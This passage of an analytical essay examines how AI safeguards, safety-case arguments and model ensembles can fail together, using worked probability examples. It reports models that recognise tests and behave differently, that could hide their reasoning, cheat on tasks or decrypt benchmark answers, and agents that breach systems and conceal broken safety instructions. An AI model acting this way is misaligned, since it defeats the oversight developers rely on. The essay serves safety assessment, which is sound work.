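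Counting shared entries can also miss dependence between different conditions. Debate is prone to collusion, and representation engineering is prone to early deception. An AI that deceives its developers may also be more willing to collude, so both techniques could fail at once even though neither condition appears in both rows. Dung and Mai consider this pair promising because it avoids almost all the shared failure modes, which is a good reason to study the combination but doesn't show that the two would fail independently.

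The list of failure modes is not exhaustive either, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It is mainly useful for identifying which conditions developers should test several techniques against at once, most obviously dangerous generalisation.

### Commercial pressure and shared funding

Dung and Mai find a trade-off between ease of adoption and diversity. The three techniques that are easiest to adopt have five or six failure modes each, while Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer but are the hardest to adopt. Companies are unlikely to adopt these two if it means falling behind their competitors.

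The trade-off is weaker than it appears in the table. After the corrections in the written analysis, iterated amplification has four failure modes, only one fewer than human feedback. Representation engineering is an exception to the trade-off because it has only two failure modes and a low cost. With only seven techniques, changing one or two verdicts makes a large difference.

Still, the safety tax differs from the other failure modes because it determines which protections developers use. If competition rules out Scientist AI and iterated amplification, and perhaps debate, the four remaining techniques are all vulnerable to early deception and dangerous generalisation. Commercial pressure alone would then have removed several layers of protection and left a set of techniques with more failure modes in common.

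Other kinds of safeguard have drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues note that filters use extra compute and that sandboxes prevent an AI from doing some tasks directly. They also warn that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI immediately halts a flagged process if its teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A company can keep a rule like this most easily when it can tolerate the delay.

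Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails 5% of the time under ordinary conditions. One-tenth of the time, competition is so intense that managers cut corners on all of them, and each then fails 55% of the time. Overall, each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If these failures were independent, all three safeguards would fail together 0.1% of the time, but here they fail together about 1.7% of the time, almost always during intense competition.

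Commercial pressure doesn't weaken every protection. Human feedback became standard partly because it makes models more useful and less likely to insult customers. But commercial pressure favours protections that also improve the product, and Dung and Mai find that these share the most failure conditions. They suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less pressure to compete, could develop the costlier techniques. Of the two costliest, they prefer Scientist AI because it doesn't need people to break down each task and has no obvious limit on its performance.

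Research efforts that have no technical connection can also be linked by their funding. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and much of the philanthropic funding for outside groups comes from people whose wealth is tied to AI companies. A sharp fall in the value of those companies could shrink company teams and outside research at the same time. Having many separate organisations would then help less than it would if their funding were independent.

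The same fall would probably also slow AI development, because investors would spend less on chips. Its net effect on risk is uncertain, however, because models already deployed would stay in use, and a company short of money might cut safety research before it cut products. Government grants, or endowments invested outside the technology industry, would make safety funding less correlated.

### When an AI works against its protections

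Unlike the faults that disable pumps, a capable AI with harmful goals might look for a way to defeat all its safeguards. Two safeguards that rarely fail together in ordinary use could then offer much less protection than their record suggests.

The UN-established Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied a breach of Hugging Face's systems that AI agents caused during an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The panel's summary of that study, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, goes further in ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He considers it almost certain that, if capabilities keep advancing and nobody solves alignment, some AIs will be "smart enough to go through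 our defenses". They might do so by persuading people instead of defeating a technical system.

The breach is only limited evidence for this. The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so the breach doesn't show how well-designed layers would perform. But the panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

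Safeguards that fail independently on random actions can still all fail on an action that an adversary chooses. Suppose that three independent safeguards each miss 1% of harmful actions, so that only one in a million gets past all three. They would almost certainly stop an AI that stumbled into a single harmful action. But an adversary that could make a million varied attempts without consequences would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past all three, and it would need fewer attempts if it learned from its failures.

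A defender can reply that the AI may not know which protections exist, and that a failed attempt could expose it. If each attempt in the example carried a 10% chance of detection, and detection ended the attempts, the adversary's chance of ever succeeding would fall from 63% to about one in 100,000. Uncertainty about the protections could also deter an AI from trying.

The strength of this reply depends on what the AI can learn about the safeguards. Developers publish outlines of them, and an AI that helped to build them would know much more. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an AI might behave well during tests and wait for a better opportunity to misbehave. They also note that a monitor can become unreliable if developers use its scores to train the model, which makes two apparently separate layers dependent.

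Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot check protections they know nothing about. Some protections depend less on secrecy. For example, controls on the materials needed for a biological attack operate outside the AI system, and an AI with full details of them would still need somebody to obtain the materials.

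## Do two arguments for safety make a safety case stronger?

In several hazardous industries, the developer or operator of a system presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Some safety cases support the same claim with two or more separate lines of argument, called argument legs.

A second argument for safety can make people more confident that a system is safe, but unlike a second protection, it doesn't itself prevent accidents. A spare brake can stop a car when the main one fails, while a second brake inspection can only make the owner more confident that the brakes work, because the first inspector may have made a mistake. The second inspection adds little if both inspectors use the same faulty gauge.

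### Two legs for critical software

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument for the software in its main protection system. One leg relied on the quality of the design process, and the other on direct examination of the finished software. A British defence standard suggested pairing a logical proof that the program is correct with a statistical analysis of tests.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work out how much confidence a second argument might add. They treat confidence as the probability that a claim is true, and doubt as the probability that it is false. Their example is the claim that a protection system fails less than once in every thousand times the plant needs it. If the system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident in the claim,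 provided the tests represent real use.

That assumption may be false. Let p be the chance that it is, and let a be the doubt that would remain after the tests if it were true. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, then

doubt = a(1 − p) + p

If a and p are both 10%, doubt is 19%. More testing reduces a, but doubt cannot fall below p. Similarly, in the beta-factor model, adding pumps cannot reduce risk below the shared term.

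A second leg with a different assumption can get below that limit. Let r be the chance that both assumptions are false. If two sound legs earn no more confidence than one, then

doubt = a(1 − r) + r

If r is 1%, as it would be if the assumptions were independent, doubt falls from 19% to 10.9%. If r is 5%, doubt falls only to 14.5%, and if the assumptions are always false together, it stays at 19%. Bloomfield and Littlewood introduce this formula for assumptions that cannot both be true. That restriction doesn't fit their numbers, but the formula holds without it.

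Legs of different kinds can give more confidence. A successful proof guarantees that the program has no faults if the specification correctly captures what the engineers need. Suppose that this assumption, like the one behind the tests, has a 10% chance of being false. The tests alone give 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the two assumptions are independent. If half of the doubt about each assumption is shared, so that both are false 5% of the time, confidence is 94.5%. If they are always false together, it is 90%, the same as with the proof alone.

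Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence between the legs. An assessor who learns that the tests misrepresented real use may suspect that the engineers also wrote the wrong specification, because they misunderstood what the system had to do. Evidence from one leg can also count against the other. A single failure in testing refutes a proof that the program has no faults, even though one failure in 6,636 demands would still support the more modest claim with 99% confidence.

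### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a testing leg and a verification leg as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of which uncertain quantities directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Theirs has six quantities:

- whether the specification is correct
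- whether the oracle is correct (the oracle is whatever decides if an output in a test is right)
- the system's true failure rate
- the test results
- the result of verifying the program against the specification
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

Both legs depend on the specification, so a mistake in it can mislead the verifiers, make the program less reliable and carry over into the oracle. Littlewood and Wright also assume, to be cautious, that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

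In their most favourable example, each leg alone leaves about 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe specification and oracle errors as positively associated in this example, but the probabilities they list make the association negative. The table shows what their formula gives as the errors coincide more often, with the chance of a specification error fixed at 35% and the chance of an oracle error fixed at 50%.

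| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after verification | Doubt after testing | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (their example) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (independent) | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

With a positive association as strong as their negative one, the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two-thirds.

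Adding a second leg can even lower confidence. In another example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. But when both legs succeed, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding successful verification to the successful tests makes the assessor's doubt almost 90 times as large.

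This happens because the assessor in the example thinks that hardly any program is perfect, and that a sound verification would almost always find the fault. The program would pass less than 1% of the time against a correct specification, but always against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. An investor might similarly distrust an audit that found no errors in a chaotic company. In this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 tests also become much weaker evidence.

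The example requires unusual beliefs, including initial near-certainty that the specification is right, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold them. They found no case in which successful tests lowered confidence after a successful verification, though in one case the tests added less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A backup system that needs only one working channel is always at least as reliable as its better channel, but two arguments combined are not guaranteed to be as strong as the better one. An assessor therefore has to ask how easily each check would have passed if its assumptions were wrong.

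### What a frontier AI safety case contains

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), tests of AI models, called evaluations, are the main evidence for safety cases across the industry. The paper cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. It divides the main claim into the claims that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Both must be true, so the argument is conjunctive and neither claim can make up for a weakness in the other, even though they look like two legs.

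Barrett and colleagues took a small part of this case with seven components. To be 95% confident in the result, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). Adding up the seven doubts, about 0.7% each, gives almost the same answer without assuming independence. If the components tend to be right together, confidence in the result is somewhat higher than the product. But Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for judgements about the future. They suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might help, but leave open how much.

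They also propose having language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. Others could then reproduce the estimates, but AI judges often share errors, and a shared error would affect every component they assessed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since presented another method, which uses the way a case breaks claims into parts, but like any calculation, it cannot correct for a shared error that nobody has included in it.

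Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a broader published case about the risk that Claude Mythos Preview acts against its developers' intentions. Much of its evidence bears on whether the model is inclined to do harm or whether it could do so undetected. A reassuring answer to either question would help even if the other answer were wrong, so the two answers can serve as separate legs of the argument. The table lists four kinds of evidence the update covers and one way each could mislead.

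| Evidence | It could mislead if |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | The new model hides problems that earlier ones showed openly |
| Patterns of use | Misbehaviour is rare, or nobody notices it |
| Monitoring of training | The model's written reasoning leaves out what matters |
| Ability to keep secrets, reason without writing it down and act carefully | The model does less than its best when tested |

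A model that concealed its reasoning and abilities could weaken all four legs at once. The overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and another model, Opus 4.7, against their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. This may have made concealment more likely by teaching them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor, which would affect the monitoring of training and any test whose graders read the reasoning. The legs also share people, because the company that built the model put the case together.

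A later model's safety case can inherit weaknesses from an earlier model's. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's statement that its overall assessment for that model was unchanged from the Mythos Preview update, with the risk still "very low". If the earlier assessment contained a mistake, the later one may contain it too.

### If the model knows it is a test

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. A company runs three sets of behavioural tests, which a safe model always passes. There is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would recognise all the tests and behave well in them. Otherwise, each set has an independent 90% chance of catching it. Passing the first set reduces the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to 3%. Passing all three reduces it only to 2.2%, and more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it further. Someone who treated the three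 sets as independent, each with a 28% chance of missing an unsafe model, would have calculated 0.24%.

The size of this effect depends on how often models recognise tests and on what they do when they recognise one. To measure the first, Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

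These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. The scores would be too low if a model hid its ability. They also depend on which model wrote the transcripts, because all the judges tended to find Claude's conversations more lifelike than those of other models. The real conversations came from public collections, which probably don't match any company's traffic.

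To measure whether models recognize tests unprompted, Anthropic has investigators examine a model's internal activity during audits and a judge score whether the idea of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

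cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in size or even in direction. For Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic had suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, with limited effects elsewhere. Its ordinary test results may therefore have been too favourable. But suspecting a test might also be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use.

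*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when one added sentence described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing.

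Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite effect in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance substantially, and giving it a false purpose for the evaluation worsened its performance. This may explain part of the contrast with peralice's result, since the sentence added there also strongly hinted at what the test was for.

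A model that recognises a test can therefore look safer or less safe than it is. In either case, several behavioural tests can be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Recognition can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Doing so inflates the model's score, which errs on the side of caution when the argument is that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that deliberately did badly would make that argument look stronger than it is.

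### Can other kinds of evidence restore independence?

A check that doesn't depend on fooling the model can be valuable even if it is mediocre. In the example with three sets of tests, suppose the company adds a check that catches only half of unsafe models, whether or not they recognise tests. Passing it would cut the remaining risk from 2.2% to 1.1%, which no number of further behavioural tests could do.

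Outside review might make two safety arguments less likely to fail together. Barrett and colleagues recommend that external challengers, whose explicit aim is to find flaws, examine a company's safety case. They could catch mistakes that staff share because they work together. But outsiders who run behavioural tests face the same obstacle as insiders, which is that the model may recognise it is being tested. Apollo Research tested early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misalignment. According to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo also saw so much test awareness that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

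Researchers can examine a model's internals instead of relying on what it says. This matters because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's recognition of being tested was "not always verbalized". But researchers still need to know that an internal signal means the same thing in real use as in tests, and *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking this requires data from deployment.

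Data from deployment has the best support so far. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details and replays them with a new model. OpenAI has used the results to find blind spots in its usual evaluations and to inform release decisions. It also built tests from incidents in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Neither result shows that such tests would catch a model that deliberately behaved well until it had a rare opportunity to do harm. Conversations with an older model may also contain few situations in which a more capable one would be dangerous.

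Models can suspect they are being tested in both replayed and real conversations. According to a comment on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, they start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and in one comparison they did so less often in simulation than in real deployment.

Few people outside the companies can use this evidence, because real conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get them. An independent reviewer therefore often has to rely on the tests that a model is most likely to recognise as tests, while the company that wants to release the model keeps the more realistic data.

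## How can dependence in an AI argument be estimated and reduced?

An outside reviewer often can't get a company's best evidence, but can still list what the company's protections have in common and work out how much that matters. The same method works for the routes in an AI risk or timeline argument. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs.

### From a list to an estimate

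1. List the routes or protections, and merge any that overlap by definition.
2. Mark in a table what each one depends on.
3. Choose the few shared conditions that matter most.
4. Estimate each item's chance of success or failure under each condition.
5. Work out the answer for each condition separately, then average the answers, weighting each by the probability of its condition.

For AI components, Ghanem lists six things to look for in the second step: training data, base model, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools and prompts, the type of check, and the standard the check uses. The table below uses an invented coding agent with four protections.

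| Protection | Depends on the model's training data | Depends on rules that cover the danger | Depends on staff having time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor built from the same model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of what the monitor flags | Yes, through the monitor | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | No | Yes | No |

All four depend on the rules. If whoever wrote them overlooked a danger, the training won't discourage it, the monitor and reviewers won't look for it, and the sandbox may not block it. The rules are therefore a good condition to start with.

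The list of conditions has to stay short because each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases. With three conditions, four routes require 32 estimates. For routes, the conditions worth keeping are uncertain ones that strongly affect several routes. For protections, a condition that disables all of them is worth keeping even if it is rare.

In a timeline example with invented numbers, there is a 60% chance that compute keeps growing at its recent pace. Each of four routes has a 40% chance of producing AGI by a certain date if that growth continues and a 10% chance if it slows.

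- If growth continues, at least one route succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.
- If growth slows, the figure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.
- The weighted average is 0.6 × 87% + 0.4 × 34%, or 66%.

Each route has a marginal chance of 28%. Four independent routes with that chance would give 73%.

The safety example also uses invented numbers. There is a 10% chance of a bad condition, such as rules that omit the danger. Each of four protections fails 80% of the time under that condition and 10% of the time otherwise.

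P(all fail) = 0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 4.1%

Each protection has a 17% marginal chance of failure, so if the four were independent, the chance that all would fail would be 0.17⁴, or 0.08%. The shared condition makes total failure about 49 times as likely.

Both calculations treat the items as independent once the condition is known. If the table leaves out another common cause, the 4.1% is probably still too low.

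### When nothing is known about the dependence

Marginal probabilities alone put limits on the answer, known as the Fréchet bounds. The chance that at least one route succeeds is no lower than the best route's chance and no higher than the sum of all the chances (or 100%, if the sum is larger). For n protections,

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest q

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative.

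| | If independent | With the shared condition | Fréchet bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four routes succeeds | 73% | 66% | 28% to 100% |
| All four protections fail | 0.08% | 4.1% | 0% to 17% |

No narrower range is possible without more information. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) proves this more generally, for the probability that at least k of n events happen, which covers majority votes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority could be wrong up to 15% of the time. It reaches 15% if errors always occur in exactly two models at once, with each of the three possible pairs wrong together 5% of the time.

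Such wide bounds rarely settle an argument, but knowing a little about the dependence narrows them. If the dependence is positive, in the strong sense of association, the probability calculated under independence becomes one end of the range. The range is then 28% to 73% for the routes and 0.08% to 17% for the protections.

Estimates of how often pairs of routes succeed or fail together also help bound the combined chance. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) covers such bounds, including the Bonferroni inequality. In the timeline example, any two routes both succeed 10% of the time. Subtracting the chances for all six pairs from the sum of the four individual chances gives a lower limit of 52% (1.12 − 0.6) on the chance that at least one route succeeds. Subtracting the chances for only three pairs that link all four routes gives an upper limit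 of 82% (1.12 − 0.3). In the safety example, any two protections fail together 7.3% of the time, so all four can't fail together more often than that.

### Why the protections lose so much more

The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. The table gives each item's chance of failing once all the earlier ones have failed.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route fails | 72% | 75% | 78% | 81% |
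| Protection fails | 17% | 43% | 71% | 79% |

A protection rarely fails in ordinary conditions, so one failure is strong evidence of the bad condition and raises its probability from 10% to 47%. Routes often fail whether or not compute keeps growing, so one failure is weaker evidence of a slowdown and raises its probability only from 40% to 50%.

The two corrections are of similar size in percentage points. The chance that at least one route succeeds falls by seven points, and the chance that at least one protection works falls by four, from 99.9% to 95.9%. The chance that every protection fails therefore rises about 40-fold, from 0.1% to 4.1%. This ratio matters more for protections because someone who relies on them cares about the small chance of disaster.

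A disjunctive argument can also lose heavily, as these variations on the timeline example show.

| Chance that compute growth continues | Each route's chance if it does | Each route's chance if it slows | Routes | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 4 | 73% | 66% |
| 70% | 40% | 0% | 4 | 73% | 61% |
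| 35% | 80% | 0% | 4 | 73% | 35% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 20 | 64% | 10% |

If every route to AGI on a list requires the same condition, the probability that at least one succeeds can't exceed the probability of that condition, even if the list has 20 routes. Treating the routes as independent overstates this probability most when the condition is unlikely and many routes depend on it.

Borrowing a beta factor gives poor answers here, though it would be quicker. If each protection fails 17% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is 1.8% with the old nuclear default of 10%, and 0.4% with the 2% measured for pumps. Matching the 4.1% requires a beta factor of about 24%, which nobody could know without first working through the conditions. The formula also assumes that failures are rare. Applied to the four routes with a beta factor of 10%, it gives a 25% chance that all of them fail. That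 can't be right, because independent routes have a 27% chance of all failing and a shared cause should raise it.

### Estimating dependence without a failure record

The main objection to these methods is that their inputs are guesses. This is true of the beta factor, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often protections fail together, as nuclear engineers can do by counting pump failures. It is less of a problem for the procedure as a whole, because analysts can measure some of the inputs, ask experts for others and vary the rest.

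**Observed co-failures.** AI systems make plenty of small mistakes, and testers can count how often two components make them together. Ghanem proposes a ratio for a model that writes code and another that checks it. The ratio divides the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that somebody else planted. If a checker misses 20% of planted flaws but 50% of the writer's, the ratio is 2.5, and the writer's flaws get through two and a half times as often as independence predicts. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of flaw, and again whenever either model changes.

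*Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests checking AI judges against a small set of trusted answers, with about 100 needed for its more elaborate methods. A sample of that size can also reveal frequent joint failures. If four protections failed together 4.1% of the time, 100 representative tests would have only a 1.5% chance of showing no joint failure. But 100 tests could easily miss a condition that arises once in a thousand uses. Testers can create such a condition on purpose, measure how often the protections fail under it, and separately estimate how likely the condition is.

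A single average correlation can mislead. In one experiment, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* changed the answer key so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together more often. The measured correlation across all ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though their majority decisions became less reliable. Counting joint failures directly would avoid this mistake. But counting ordinary errors doesn't show how protections would perform against an AI trying to defeat them.

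**Expert judgement.** Few people have useful intuitions about correlation coefficients, so it is easier to ask an expert how likely a route is to succeed if compute growth slows, and how likely if it doesn't. The answers should be consistent with the expert's other beliefs. The figures in the timeline example imply that each route has a 28% chance overall, so an expert who gives those figures but puts the chance at 40% has to revise one or the other. Similarly, the inputs to the safety example imply that a fourth protection would fail 79% of the time after the other three had failed, so an expert who finds that too high has to revise at least one input.

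**Sensitivity analysis.** The last resort is to vary the inputs and see which of them change the conclusion.

| Input to the safety example | Range tried | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad condition | 5% to 20% | 2.1% to 8.2% |
| Failure rate under the bad condition | 50% to 90% | 0.6% to 6.6% |
| Failure rate otherwise | 5% to 20% | 4.1% to 4.2% |

The ordinary failure rate is the easiest of the three to measure, but a developer who halved it would gain almost nothing. In the timeline example, raising the chance of continued compute growth from 40% to 80% moves the answer from 55% to 77%. That 22-point change is larger than the seven-point change from correcting for dependence, so a forecaster should spend more time on compute growth than on the exact correlation between routes.

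Risk analysts use similar methods in larger models. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) keeps what is known about each input fixed and changes only how the inputs vary together. It compares results when the inputs are independent, when they follow a specified pattern, and when they combine in whatever way makes the result most extreme. In the paper's worked example, ignoring or simplifying the dependence made the range of plausible outcomes look too narrow. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) makes a similar comparison for a fault tree of a pressure tank. Earlier research had found that assuming independence underestimated the tank's chance of failure.

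### Choosing components that fail at different times

Once an analyst knows which condition matters, the obvious remedy is to add a component whose failure doesn't depend on it. A fifth protection like the other four would lower the chance of total failure from 4.1% to 3.3%. One that failed half the time, whatever the conditions, would lower it to 2.1%, even though it would fail about three times as often overall as each of the others.

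Experiments with AI models show smaller gains. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) built groups of models by repeatedly adding the one whose answers gave the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, their best group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a group chosen by accuracy alone. The accuracy rule picked four OpenAI models in a row. Another rule, which penalised models for giving similar answers, did no better than about 17.3% because it added weak models early. Choosing models by new information also needs many questions with known answers. The researchers used about 6,700 to estimate how the models' errors overlapped.

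Turkmen and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what more models can achieve. In their model, each answer depends partly on a difficulty that all models share and partly on individual luck. If every model has the same error rate ε, and the underlying scores of any two have correlation ρ, then even an unlimited number of models leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The average correlation on the medical questions was 0.55. With that value, models that are each wrong 20% of the time could never get below about 13% as a group. Halving the correlation would lower the limit to about 5%.

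Researchers can estimate how diverse a group of models is without an answer key. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures how well two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts compress together, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Replies with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The advantage disappeared when four of the five models had to agree, because the diverse groups then left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the rest. The gains were modest partly because the 38 models, from 20 providers, differed so little.

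Making a panel more diverse can also reduce its accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five openly released judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on a general test. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading judges from different companies. On a safety test, where the leading judges had little advantage, the mixed panel did best.

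A single good model is sometimes more accurate than a majority vote. Voting in threes cut Ron and colleagues' mean failures by two-thirds, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often missed it because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. However, a user needs examples with trusted answers to identify the best model.

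### Changing the method instead of the supplier

Buying a model from a second vendor is the simplest way to add variety, and mixing models did help in Nogueira and colleagues' programming study. But vendors' training data overlaps, so Ghanem calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. Ghanem cites a comparison in which nine models from several vendors made broadly the same coding errors.

A different kind of check can avoid the overlap. A program that scans for memory errors and a proof that code meets its specification don't share a language model's tendencies. But each kind of check catches only some problems. A memory scanner doesn't check whether the right people have access to a file, and a test that looks for crashes will miss a data leak that doesn't cause one. A proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the system are correct.

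All these tools need someone to decide what the software should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a different family of models makes errors less correlated, but that a reviewer without an external specification is still "checking code against code". In the safety example, the bad condition is a set of rules that omits the danger, so a proof that the agent follows those rules would fail along with everything else. A protection that avoids this shared failure would have to include a check of the rules themselves, perhaps by a separate team that looks for harms they don't mention.

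People can provide such a check, but a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions, which can destroy the reviewer's independence. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This takes more of their time, so it suits a few important decisions better than many small ones.

### Separating the evidence

Different teams can still fail together if they all learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two causes of joint failure. Some errors come from chance events in training, such as a random starting point, and retraining may fix them. Others arise because the data contains no examples of something, and retraining on the same data cannot fix those, however often it is repeated.

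Their lower bound shows how much more data may be necessary. Suppose a rare group makes up a fraction p of the population, and a basic sample contains 1/p people. A sample t times that size has about an e⁻ᵗ chance of containing nobody from the group. In the worst case, every model trained on a sample that misses the group fails on that group. Getting the chance of joint failure below one in a thousand then takes a sample about seven times the basic size.

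Cohen and colleagues point out that when more data isn't available, two models trained on separate halves of the existing data can have a better guarantee against joint error than one model trained on all of it and used twice. However, each model learns from less data and may be less accurate by itself. The result is only suggestive for language models, because it covers simple yes-or-no classification in which a perfect rule exists, and because different developers train on much of the same text.

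Rerunning a forecasting simulation a million times removes the chance variation between runs, but not an error in METR's time horizons or in a shared projection of compute. Two groups that start from different measurements can expose such an error if they record their estimates before comparing them. They should still compare them afterwards, because a forecaster who never reads others' work may repeat a mistake they have already corrected.
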